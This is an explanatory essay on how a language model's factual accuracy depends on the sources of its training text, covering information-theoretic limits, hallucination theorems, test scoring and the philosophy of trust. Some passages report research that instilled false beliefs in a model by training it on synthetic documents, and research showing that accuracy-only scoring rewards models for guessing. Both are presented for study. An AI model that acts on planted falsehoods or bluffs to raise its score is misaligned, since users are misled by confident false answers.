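# How a language model's factual accuracy depends on how its training text was produced

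## What it means for training text to depend on the facts

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text, called its corpus, to continue any passage it is given. Such models answer questions about history, medicine, law and current events, drawing mostly on sentences that people or machines wrote earlier. Their *factual accuracy*, the share of their answers to factual questions that are true, therefore depends partly on things outside the program, such as whether a reporter went to the scene, a thermometer worked, or an editor looked up a date. Developers also train models on *synthetic text*, which is written by other models and often connects to the facts only through still earlier text.

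### How a model gets its facts

Developers build a model in stages, and pretraining comes first. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it gives a high probability to each token in the corpus, given the tokens before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the quantity that pretraining minimises as

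L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub>[−log p̂(x)]

Here p is the distribution of text in the corpus, x is a passage from it, and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives that passage. The formula depends only on the text and the model, not on the world the text describes, so a model that predicts a wrong date in the corpus well scores as highly as one that predicts a right date equally well.

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) illustrates this with two prompts. A model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and it completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". People check the first answer against the history of spaceflight and the second against a novel, but the model produces both by finding likely words. Shanahan concludes that the bare model has no access to any external reality against which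 to measure its output.

The corpus is mostly ordinary web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76.1% of the mixture, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Other recipes are similar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares four mixtures, and general web text makes up between 76.9% and 100% of each.

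How well a model retains a fact depends heavily on how often the corpus mentions it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on a question rises with the number of related documents in the corpus, and that it falls when researchers remove those documents before pretraining. Plain word counts can also steer an answer. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the case of Barack Obama, whose name appears most often alongside Chicago in the original training data. In a simulated corpus where Washington takes that place, the estimated prediction switches to Washington. (Retraining a large model on an altered corpus was impractical, so this is an estimate from observational data.)

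After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Some of the feedback comes from people, or models standing in for them, who score answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Truthful AI* that this favours truth only if the raters reliably penalise falsehood, which is hard when a claim takes time to check but its appeal is immediately obvious. Other feedback comes from tasks with a *verifier*, a person, program or model that accepts or rejects a piece of text as correct. For example, a program can run the model's code or compare its answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer.

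Verifiers of this kind help a great deal with mathematics but seem to help little with recalling particular facts. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for ten models that range from 36.2 to 96.7 on the MATH test, but only from 26.7 to 37.2 on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The team's own newer reasoning model scores 96.2 on MATH, against 49.2 for its predecessor, but drops from 37.2 to 30.9 on PopQA. The comparison is loose because the two generations differ in more than post-training, but it fits the mechanism, since working through a proof doesn't reveal who directed a little-known film.

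A deployed system may search the web or call other software while it answers. A *closed-book answer* is one given without such help, using only what training stored in the model. Search gives the system more recent information about the world, but the system still depends on text. Evans and colleagues noted that retrieval shifts much of the problem of truthfulness to building reliable sources.

### The observer and the guesser

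Suppose two people each post "the bridge is open" on a town's web page on the same morning. The first walked down to the river and watched cars cross, while the second stayed at home and wrote the sentence because bridges are usually open. The bridge is open, so both sentences are true. If the council had closed it overnight, the first person would have found a barrier and written "the bridge is closed", but the second would still have posted "the bridge is open".

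The observer followed a *fact-sensitive process*, meaning that the text would probably have been different if the fact had been different. Philosophers use related tests, called *sensitivity* and *safety*, when they ask whether a belief amounts to knowledge. Fact-sensitivity comes in degrees and is always relative to a particular fact. An observer's post depends less on the state of the bridge in thick fog than on a clear day, and in neither case does it depend on why the council closed the road.

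A sentence can be true, and a source can be reliable, without depending on the facts. Suppose a bridge closes on five days a year and a guesser posts "open" every morning without checking. Of the 365 posts, 360 are true, a rate of 98.6%, but none depends on the state of the bridge, and the posts are wrong on the five days when drivers most need them. A sensor with crossed wires shows the opposite case. It prints "closed" whenever the bridge is open and "open" whenever it is closed, so every line in its log is false. The log still tracks the bridge perfectly, and anyone who knew about the wiring could use it to work out the bridge's true state.

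### The same text trains the same model

Training software receives a string of tokens. If someone who observed a fact and someone who guessed it write identical sentences, swapping one sentence for the other doesn't change the computation, so training with the same random settings produces the same model. How a sentence was produced can affect the model's parameters only if it affected the text.

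Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran an experiment that bears on how much marks of authority matter, such as a named expert or a well-known institute. They had a model write tens of thousands of documents (articles, papers, textbook passages) that all took some false statement for granted, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an existing chat model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The resulting model often used the false figure without being asked about it directly, as when writing code for a smart oven, and it mostly kept to the figure when challenged.

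In a follow-up, they rewrote the documents to feature famous, credible people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none at all. These changes did not affect how well training instilled the false statement, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. They tested only further training of a finished model on uniformly false documents, and they cite earlier work in which models seemed to learn to favour trustworthy-looking sources. Credibility may therefore still matter in pretraining on a corpus where sources disagree.

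Plausibility mattered much more. The model would use an inverse *cube* law of gravity in physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. How likely the model found a false statement before the new training predicted fairly well how firmly the statement would take hold. The resistance to a falsehood therefore came from everything else the model had already absorbed, and not from any test against real gravity or real ovens.

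Even if the parameters record only the text, how the text was produced matters when it covers many facts. It hardly matters for a single sentence, which could be right by luck, but luck is unlikely to get many facts right. Suppose each of twenty bridges is as likely to be open as closed. Someone who tosses a coin for each gets all twenty right about once in a million attempts (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), whereas twenty people who go and look will get them all right on most days. When a corpus is right about thousands of unrelated facts like these, the plausible explanation is that people or instruments were responding to those facts.

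How the corpus was produced also determines what it would have contained had the facts been different, which matters in practice once the facts change. A developer who collects the town's web page again next month gets an updated record from the observer but the same sentence from the guesser. A test that included only questions both happened to get right would not reveal this difference.

### Kinds of text, from instrument logs to fiction

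Real text falls on a scale between the observer and the guesser. The kinds of text below are only roughly in order, and a bad example of one kind can easily rank below a good example of the next.

| Kind of text | What ties it to the fact | How the tie fails |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument log | A sensor whose state depends on the quantity | Faults, poor calibration, bad placement |
| Eyewitness report | The perception and memory of someone present | Mistakes, bias, lies |
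| Encyclopedia entry | Editors who consult sources closer to the fact | Weak sources, entries nobody updates |
| Model output written from a source | The source that someone supplied | Misreadings, or an error in the source |
| Unaided model output | Whatever the corpus held on the matter | Rare facts, and anything after the corpus ends |
| Repeated rumour | At best one observation, long ago | Each repetition copies the last, whatever the facts |
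| Fiction | Real settings and customs in the background | The plot does not depend on events |

Instrument logs and eyewitness reports are *fresh data*, text that records new observations of the world. Other kinds of text either repeat information from earlier observations, with varying accuracy, or are made up.

Rumour does more damage than its place in the table suggests, because pretraining favours statements that appear often. In 2021 Evans and colleagues showed that GPT-3, then a leading model, would answer that people use 10% of their brains. They argued that a larger model with the same training objective would imitate such misconceptions better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that post-training has since removed many errors of this type, but the preference for common statements also appears in models' internal representations. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings* (2025) describes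 the notion of "truth" that researchers find inside pretrained models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. This consistency is a good substitute for truth only where most writers responded to the facts rather than copying one another.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) observed in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that a corpus contains many sentences nobody meant as fact, such as ones about dragons living behind a mountain range, and that a model may draw on them in the wrong context. Training only on true sentences would not solve the problem, they wrote, because a model given "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well infer that "Leila owns a cat" is a likely sentence.

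Unaided model output is the hardest kind of text to classify, because its sensitivity varies from one fact to the next. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. There is no reason to think those answers would have been different if Kalai had been born in spring. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, however. If he had been born a day later, every biography would give the later date, and so would the models. For well-documented facts, then, a model's output is indirectly fact-sensitive, through the people who kept the records.

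Whether text depends on the facts is a separate question from whether a person or a machine produced it. A weather station's log is machine-made and highly fact-sensitive, though it isn't synthetic text, because no language model wrote it. A novelist and a gossip are human, but their sentences may not depend on events at all. A model's summary of a bridge inspection report is synthetic, but it still depends on the bridge, because the inspector's report does. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) draws a relevant distinction from the developmental psychology of learning. It contrasts truth-seeking processes, which revise a picture of the world against evidence, with processes that pass a picture on faithfully whether or not it is accurate, and it places language models in the second group, along with writing, print and libraries. Faithful transmission preserves fact-sensitivity if the first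 writer's text had it, but it preserves errors equally well.

*Grounded synthetic text* is text that a model writes from a supplied source, or that developers keep only if it passes a check against the facts. Text written from a source depends on the facts only if the source does. Slocum and colleagues, for example, used false documents about baking that a model wrote from a detailed description they supplied. The description was invented, so the documents depended closely on their source but not at all on how anyone bakes.

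### Three claims to test

The picture so far suggests three general claims, which differ a good deal in strength.

A model can learn a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, only through some channel from that fact. The channel may be a passage in the corpus, a rater's judgement, a verifier or a search result, and it may be indirect, as when other recorded facts imply the fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) starts from a similar premise, that whatever a model "knows" must derive from its training data. The researchers invented facts unrelated to any real ones and trained a model on sentences stating them until it had memorised them. Text alone is therefore enough to make a model assert something, but the model needs a channel from the fact to be right other than by luck.

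Training text that is more sensitive to the facts should give a more accurate model, but this is not certain, because accuracy also depends on how often the corpus repeats a fact, the size of the model, and how developers train and sample from it. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) reports that continuing to train a model on fact-rich text such as Wikipedia did not guarantee better accuracy. Changing both the training method and the rule for choosing words cut errors about named entities from 33.3% to 14.5% in models of that period. Testing the claim requires a comparison that varies the source of the text and keeps everything else fixed.

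Machine-written text can weaken the link between a model and the facts, because unaided model output adds no new observations and introduces errors that later models may learn. Researchers have studied an extreme form of this problem called *model collapse*, in which a series of models, each trained at least partly on the output of the one before, loses rare content and accumulates errors. Evans and colleagues foresaw a more ordinary difficulty in 2021, that developers may struggle to filter web text for accuracy once AI systems write most of it. But some machine-written text is still tied to the facts. A model's summary of a bridge inspection report is as good a guide to the bridge as the report itself, provided the model copied correctly. The overall effect probably depends on what share of synthetic text is based, like this summary, on someone's observations.

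## Theory: how much a model can learn from its training text

Information theory, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another, makes exact the claim that a model can learn a contingent fact only through some channel from that fact. The result is an upper limit on accuracy that depends on the text and not on the model's size or design. A separate theorem, about facts that a corpus mentions only once, explains why a model makes errors even when every sentence in its corpus is true.

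### From the world to the answer

Take one contingent fact, such as the date on which a bridge first opened. Call the fact W, the corpus C, the model M and its closed-book answer A. They form a chain:

W → C → M → A

Each item depends on the one before it, and perhaps on randomness that has nothing to do with the bridge, such as the random starting values of training. No arrow runs directly from the bridge to the model, so the bridge can affect the answer only by way of the corpus. (The user's question has to be neutral too. Someone who asks "Why did they open it in the snow?" has supplied information that the corpus may lack.)

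Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a fact with 1,024 equally likely values has ten, because ten yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one value. Mathematicians write the uncertainty about W as H(W), its *entropy*, and the average uncertainty left for someone who has the whole corpus as H(W | C). The difference between them is the *mutual information*:

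I(W; C) = H(W) − H(W | C)

Mutual information is zero exactly when the corpus is equally likely to contain any given text whatever the fact is, as with the guesser's daily post about the bridge. It is therefore a numerical measure related to fact-sensitivity, averaged over all the values the fact might have had.

The *data-processing inequality* states that no step along the chain can add information about W:

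I(W; A) ≤ I(W; C)

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a proof that fits on one line:

I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A) ≤ H(W) − H(W | A, C) = H(W) − H(W | C) = I(W; C)

The "≤" holds because additional information, here the corpus, cannot raise uncertainty on average. The equality after it holds because an answer computed from the corpus adds no information once the corpus is known. The proof does not depend on the number of parameters, the training method or the computing budget, so the limit applies to every model.

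*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) applies the inequality to numerical records. If an insurance analyst reduces a table of claims to the sentence "loss development was adverse", a reader can still tell whether losses developed badly, but no model that sees only the sentence can reconstruct the table. The paper also discusses experiments in which some people described wines and others tried to match the descriptions to the wines. Even experienced tasters often did little better than chance, because the descriptions had lost what distinguished one wine from another.

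The inequality limits how much a model can learn from a corpus, whether or not the corpus's sentences are true. The log of the sensor with crossed wires holds complete information about the bridge, but a model that only imitated the log would be wrong every time. The limit assumes the best possible use of the text, and a model that only imitates the text can fall far short of that limit.

### How search, tools and fresh data add channels

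A system that searches the web before it answers has a second route from the world, through the search results S. The limit becomes

I(W; A) ≤ I(W; C, S) = I(W; C) + I(W; S | C)

where the last term is what the results reveal about W beyond what the corpus already revealed. If the search returns only pages that were in the corpus, this term is zero. The search may still help in practice, because the model may have failed to retain those pages, but it has not raised the ceiling. If the search returns this morning's post from someone standing at the bridge, the ceiling goes up.

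Systems often choose each search based on earlier results, a case Scarlett and Cevher also cover. If each result depends only on the fact and on the query that produced it, the results together reveal at most the sum of what each reveals given its query. Choosing queries well can make each result more informative, but all the information still comes from the results. The same reasoning applies to a tool that reads a thermometer, or to a human rater who knows when the bridge opened and gives wrong dates lower scores during post-training.

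Fresh data gives the next model information about the bridge's present state, which could at best be predicted from the old corpus. (An equation for how much fresh data keeps errors in check when each model learns partly from the one before belongs with the discussion of changing facts.) *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws a similar distinction: more computation can bring a system closer to the limit set by its inputs, while new observations move that limit.

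Developers can also put a numerical record into the text that a model reads when it answers. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that this restores the missing information, but object that large records do not fit. A mid-sized company's computer network may generate a million or more login records a day. They also want properties that a language model lacks, such as giving an identical answer each time. All three list an affiliation with a company, Duo Dimensio, and propose a new class of models trained on numerical records, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The inequality supports the narrower conclusion that a system needs access to the record in some form.

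### From bits to errors

*Fano's inequality* converts missing information into a minimum error rate. Let e be the probability that the answer is wrong and m the number of values the fact could have. Suppose someone sees the answer A and wants to find out the true value. They can first ask whether A is right, which settles at most one bit of uncertainty. If A is wrong, which happens with probability e, they still have to find the true value among the m − 1 others, which takes at most log₂(m − 1) bits. Hence

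H(W | A) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(m − 1)

where H₂(e) is the uncertainty, never more than one bit, about whether an answer with error probability e is wrong. When all m values are equally likely, this simplifies to

e ≥ 1 − (I(W; A) + 1) / log₂ m

For a fact with m = 1,024 equally likely values, log₂ m is 10. If the corpus contains 4 bits of information about the fact, the model's answer contains at most 4, and its error rate is at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10, or one half. This limit applies to a model of any size trained on the same text.

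It can easily do worse, because accuracy also depends on how the corpus spreads its 4 bits. The corpora below all hold 4 bits per fact (very nearly 4 in the top row), but the best possible accuracy differs greatly between them.

| What the corpus contains about each fact | Best accuracy if the model must answer |
|---|---|
| One value, which is right half the time and otherwise random | 50% |
| The true value with probability 40%, otherwise nothing | 40% |
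| A true statement that narrows the fact to 64 values | 1.6% |

The corpus in the middle row has an advantage that the percentages don't measure. A model that remembered it perfectly could identify which facts were missing and decline to answer instead of giving false answers. The corpus in the top row yields more correct answers, but nothing in it distinguishes the right values from the wrong ones.

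The minimum error of one half also assumes that only an exact answer counts as right. Scarlett and Cevher give a version that accepts near misses, where the effective number of possibilities falls as more values count as right. If the 1,024 values are consecutive days and any answer within a week of the truth is accepted, up to 15 values count as right, and the minimum error falls to about 18%.

A model can be accurate with almost no information about the particular case when one answer is far more likely than the rest. If a bridge closes on five days a year, there are only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about whether it is open on any given day. Someone who guesses "open" every day will nearly always be right, but the guesses give no information about which days it closes. A high score on a test whose answers are mostly predictable is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned individual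 facts.

### What the bound does not forbid

A mathematical truth could not have been otherwise, so its entropy is zero and the inequality places no limit on learning it. Learning it can still be hard because of the computation required. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a system seems to gain knowledge without new information from outside. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, reached superhuman strength from the rules and its own practice, without any human games. In classical information theory, neither case adds information, because the theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best move from the rules alone. A real learner has limited computing power, so it gains knowledge by working out such consequences.

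*Epiplexity* is a proposed measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, excluding whatever that learner cannot predict. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and moving shapes emerge that are not specified in the rules. A learner without enough computing power to simulate every cell can still learn the shapes and how they behave. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy but almost no structure to learn. A stranger's birthday is more like one of these passwords, because a learner can't compute it from the person's name the way it could work out a strategy from a game's rules.

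Extra computation can also help a model recover information that is already in its input. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, goes through the letters one by one and correctly finds one D. Synthetic text that works through such steps may help a later model for the same reason, even though it contains no new observations.

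Some contingent facts also follow from others. Suppose one page records that the council closes the bridge whenever the river rises above three metres, and another records a river gauge reading of 3.4 metres on 9 March. No sentence in the corpus mentions a closure that day, but the two pages together imply one, so a model that combines them can produce a true sentence that nobody wrote.

### Many sources, or one source many times

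A model can also be more accurate than any of its sources, if their errors are independent. Suppose five people each report whether a bridge is open, each report is right with probability 70%, and nobody's mistake makes anyone else's more likely. A model that follows the majority is right when three, four or all five are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

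The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, and about 98% of the time with 25 independent reports of the same quality.

If the other four people copied the first person's post, all five posts are right or wrong together, so the majority is still right only 70% of the time. The same is true if only three of the five posts repeat a single report, because those three always form a majority, whatever the other two people saw.

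Measuring the information in bits leads to the same conclusion. If the bridge is as likely to be open as closed, one report that is 70% accurate holds about 0.12 bits about it. Scarlett and Cevher show that observations with independent errors hold at most the sum of their separate amounts, which is about 0.59 bits for five reports. The actual total is about 0.45 bits because the reports partly repeat one another, while five copies of one report still hold only 0.12 bits. A model can learn more from the corpus than any single report holds without violating the data-processing inequality, which limits it to the information in the corpus as a whole.

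Taking the majority answer helps only when each source is right more often than not. Suppose five people independently report whether a bridge is open, and each is right 40% of the time, perhaps because the bridge looks closed from the road. The majority is then right only about 32% of the time. Pooling reports reduces errors that vary from person to person but reinforces errors that people share, so a model's preference for frequent statements can make it more or less accurate. In experiments on mixtures of true and false statements, trained models were more accurate than their sources under some conditions.

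### Why accurate text is not enough

Pooling deals with false statements in the training text, but a model can also make false statements after training only on true ones. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know".

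The theorem concerns *arbitrary facts*, which follow no pattern. Each question has a fixed set of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The correct answer is drawn at random from that set, with every possibility equally likely, and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data consist of N independent examples, each pairing a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know", and contain no errors. Each fact can be written in only one way, and users later ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data.

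A *singleton* is a question that the training data answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Write k for the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. Then, whatever training algorithm the developer uses, the rate of false answers satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with probability at least 99% over the choice of facts and training examples. The term δ measures *miscalibration*. To compute it, one takes the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/k, and compares their total probability under the model with their share of the training data.

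An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of singletons in a sample to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. In the same way, a high singleton rate in training data implies that users will often ask about facts that the data never mention. The errors that the theorem describes come from those missing facts, which the model has to guess because it has not had even one chance to memorise them.

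The proof compares writing true sentences with recognising them. In the recognition test, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones, and the model acts as a judge by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/k. Kalai and colleagues show that, apart from correction terms, the model's rate of false answers is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. If the corpus omits a person's birthday, no judge can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones.

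### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million correct statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.2. With 365 possible dates there are 364 wrong answers for each person, so 2/k is about 0.005, and the term that depends on N is about 0.015. A well-calibrated model (δ near zero) will therefore give a false date at least 18.0% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the lower limit is close to the best possible.

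The lower limit on the error rate falls quickly with fewer examples. With one million birthday statements and the same singleton rate, it would be only 7.7%, and with 10,000 statements the formula would give no limit. The simplified result, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, holds only for large corpora, calibrated models and questions with many possible answers.

Calibration is the easiest condition for a developer to change. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors. But if only 5% of the training examples have that reply, the model gives it far too much probability, so δ is 0.95 and the lower limit on errors disappears. Pretraining pushes models away from always giving this answer, because whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the corpus better. Obituary writers give dates of birth and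 seldom write that they don't know one, so a model that imitates obituaries also gives a date.

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that innovation leads to false statements with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. They work in the original setting, which has no questions and counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the corpus could have produced. A larger corpus does not remove the problem, which a model can avoid only by never going beyond its training text.

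Their proof assumes that, given the corpus, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. This assumption fits birthdays but not the closure of the bridge on 9 March, which a model could infer from the river level and the council's rule. Kalai and Vempala likewise distinguished arbitrary facts from those that someone can work out systematically. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect the same errors in arithmetic, or in geographical facts that a model can infer from others.

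For rare arbitrary facts, actual models probably do worse than the theorem requires, because they do not reliably memorise what they have seen once. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes infrequent information as partly learned or absent. *Under the Influence* (2026) trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested only facts whose two entities (such as Warsaw and Poland) appeared together at least ten times, on the expectation that fewer mentions would be too little evidence for the model to learn from. Ten is a working threshold, not a measured one, but it suggests that a fact can be stated correctly in a corpus and still be effectively missing from the model.

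### Abstaining, and how tests are scored

A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a false answer by replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are not inevitable for a finished system. A program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers would never make one if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could move models toward giving that reply when they lack a fact, but the researchers argue that the usual tests discourage it.

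Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Guessing a stranger's birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Suppose two models each know 800 of 1,000 birthdays. The model that abstains on the other 200 scores 800 and makes no false statements. The model that guesses makes about 199.5 false statements on average but ranks higher, with an average score of about 800.5. If the 200 questions it couldn't answer were yes-or-no questions, guessing would gain it about 100 points. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

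They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With t at 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so on average a model that is 95% sure gains half a point by answering, while one that guesses a birthday loses almost 9. In the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again name scoring by accuracy as a cause of unwarranted guessing.

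Search reduces the problem by supplying facts that the model did not learn in training, but a test that rewards guessing still rewards it whenever the search finds nothing. The scoring rule also affects any comparison of training corpora. If one model may abstain and another must answer, the share of their answers that are true may differ because one guesses more often, rather than because of what their training text taught them.

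## Philosophy: whether accuracy borrowed from human writers can be relied on

A model that gives 1564 as the year of Shakespeare's birth is right because a parish register in Stratford recorded his baptism that April, and because biographers have repeated the year ever since. Information theory limits how much of that record could have reached the model, but it doesn't settle whether a reader who knows nothing about Shakespeare should trust the model's answer. Most people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have never worked through the proof, so borrowing can't be the whole problem. Philosophers who distrust models therefore have to identify something that goes wrong when a model borrows but not when a student borrows from an encyclopedia.

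### Sensitivity, safety and copying

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that people know a fact only if they would not have believed it had it been false, a condition called *sensitivity*. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that shows ten past four, and it happens to be ten past four. Her belief is true, but she would have believed the same thing at half past four, so she doesn't know the time. Fact-sensitivity is a slightly weaker version of this test, applied to text instead of beliefs.

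*Safety* requires that a belief could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) illustrates this with a national lottery. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper has a safe belief, because such papers go to great lengths to print the correct numbers.

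An answer can be safe without being sensitive. A model without search, asked today for the capital of France, answers "Paris". It would have given the same answer if the French government had moved to Lyon last week, after the corpus ended, so the answer isn't sensitive to where the capital is now. But the answer is safe because countries hardly ever move their capitals, so it could not easily have been false.

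Fred Dretske, who built a theory of knowledge on information theory, considered what happens when a message passes through several hands. If a chart carries the information that a patient has measles, and a photocopy carries the information on the chart, then the photocopy carries the information that the patient has measles. This is his *Xerox principle*, and it depends on every link. A copier that drops a line loses whatever the line recorded, and no later copy can restore it unless someone goes back to the patient or to another record. (The data-processing inequality gives the same result for average amounts of information.)

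Dretske counted a signal as carrying information only if it made the fact certain, partly because under any lower standard, reliability can fall with each link in a chain. If each copyist reproduces a date correctly 99% of the time, and no error undoes an earlier one, the date has an 82% chance of being right after 20 copyists and a 37% chance after 100. Hardly any written record, even a parish register, makes a fact certain, so for real text it makes more sense to ask how much accuracy is lost at each link.

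### The charge of indifference

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that models are indifferent to the truth of what they produce. They borrowed the idea from Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to avoid it. According to the slides for a talk by Wyatt, in *Output first*, the three distinguish *soft* bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead anyone about what the speaker is doing, from *hard* bullshit, which does. They hold that models produce at least the soft kind. Whether models also produce the hard kind depends on whether a program can intend anything.

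They state their premises most clearly in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion piece for Scientific American. They argue that no step in predicting the next word checks whether the text is true, and they see little reason to think the outputs are connected to any internal representation of the world. They conclude that a model is bullshitting even when its sentences are true.

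This is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits post-training less well, because raters and verifiers may reward correct answers. According to Wyatt, Gunkel and Coghlan made a similar objection in 2025, arguing that models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, at least to some extent.

Indifference also doesn't imply unreliability. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but people rely on it because its reading changes when the temperature does. If "indifferent" means only that a program has no attitudes, then every instrument is indifferent, whether or not its output depends on the facts. The argument bears on accuracy only if "indifferent" means that no part of the process responds to the truth. That is a claim about how particular systems work, so it could be true of some models and not others.

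### Reliable and still unsafe

Pritchard grants that generative AI is highly likely to give accurate answers, but argues that people still shouldn't trust it. His main argument has four premises.

1. Relying on a source is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong.
2. People know something only if they formed the belief in a way that could not easily have led them to a false one.
3. A source can be right nearly all the time and still be easily wrong.
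4. Generative AI is a source of this kind.

It follows that generative AI is untrustworthy, and that people can't gain knowledge by believing something solely because it came from generative AI. He doesn't rule out gaining knowledge with its help. Someone who checks an answer against an independent source may end up with a safe belief.

The third premise rests on two examples, the lottery and a parachute that opens 99% of the time. He argues that if a design flaw makes the parachute nearly fail on every jump, it could easily fail on this one, and nobody should trust it. Some readers may feel that the 1% chance of death is enough to explain their reluctance, without appealing to safety. The lottery is the better example because most people hesitate to say they know their ticket lost, even though the odds of being wrong are tiny.

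He has a separate argument about the kind of trust people place in one another, which requires an informant to present what they believe to be true. He uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils might feel betrayed if they found out, but he says they can and should rely on what she teaches them. Her lessons are accurate because biologists were accurate, and her own disbelief doesn't interfere. The example suggests that borrowed accuracy can be good enough to rely on even when the person passing on the information doesn't believe it. If so, a model's lack of beliefs would not be enough to make it unsafe to rely on, and the argument that it is unsafe would depend on the fourth premise.

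Part of his evidence for that premise is that models invent information, including nonexistent sources. He observes that a model usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, and he takes this as a sign of "epistemic indifference" (Johan Fredrikzon's term) rather than confusion or deceit. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false oven temperature mostly kept to that figure when challenged. A model's readiness to retract seems to vary from one statement to another, depending on how firmly training has fixed each one.

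A model may also describe one image correctly and get another badly wrong, even though people can't tell the two apart. A text model might fail similarly when someone rewords a question. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. They point out that researchers have often credited a model with knowing a fact if it filled in one such blank correctly. If a model passes this test but fails on the rewording, its correct answer could easily have been wrong.

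A model can also give a wrong answer by chance. Developers can set how often the program picks something other than the most likely word, a setting that Scientific American calls the temperature. If a model gives the correct year, 1564, a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% over nearby years, it can still pick a wrong year, just as a lottery ticket can win despite the odds. Unlike in a lottery, a developer can remove this particular risk by having the program always choose the most likely word.

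Pritchard gives no error rates, and he treats generative AI as a single source. Judgments of reliability depend heavily on how broadly a source is defined. A newspaper that prints the lottery numbers carefully may also print careless gardening tips, and he judges the numbers on their own. By the same standard, a model's answers about Shakespeare's birth should be judged separately from its answers about obscure journal articles.

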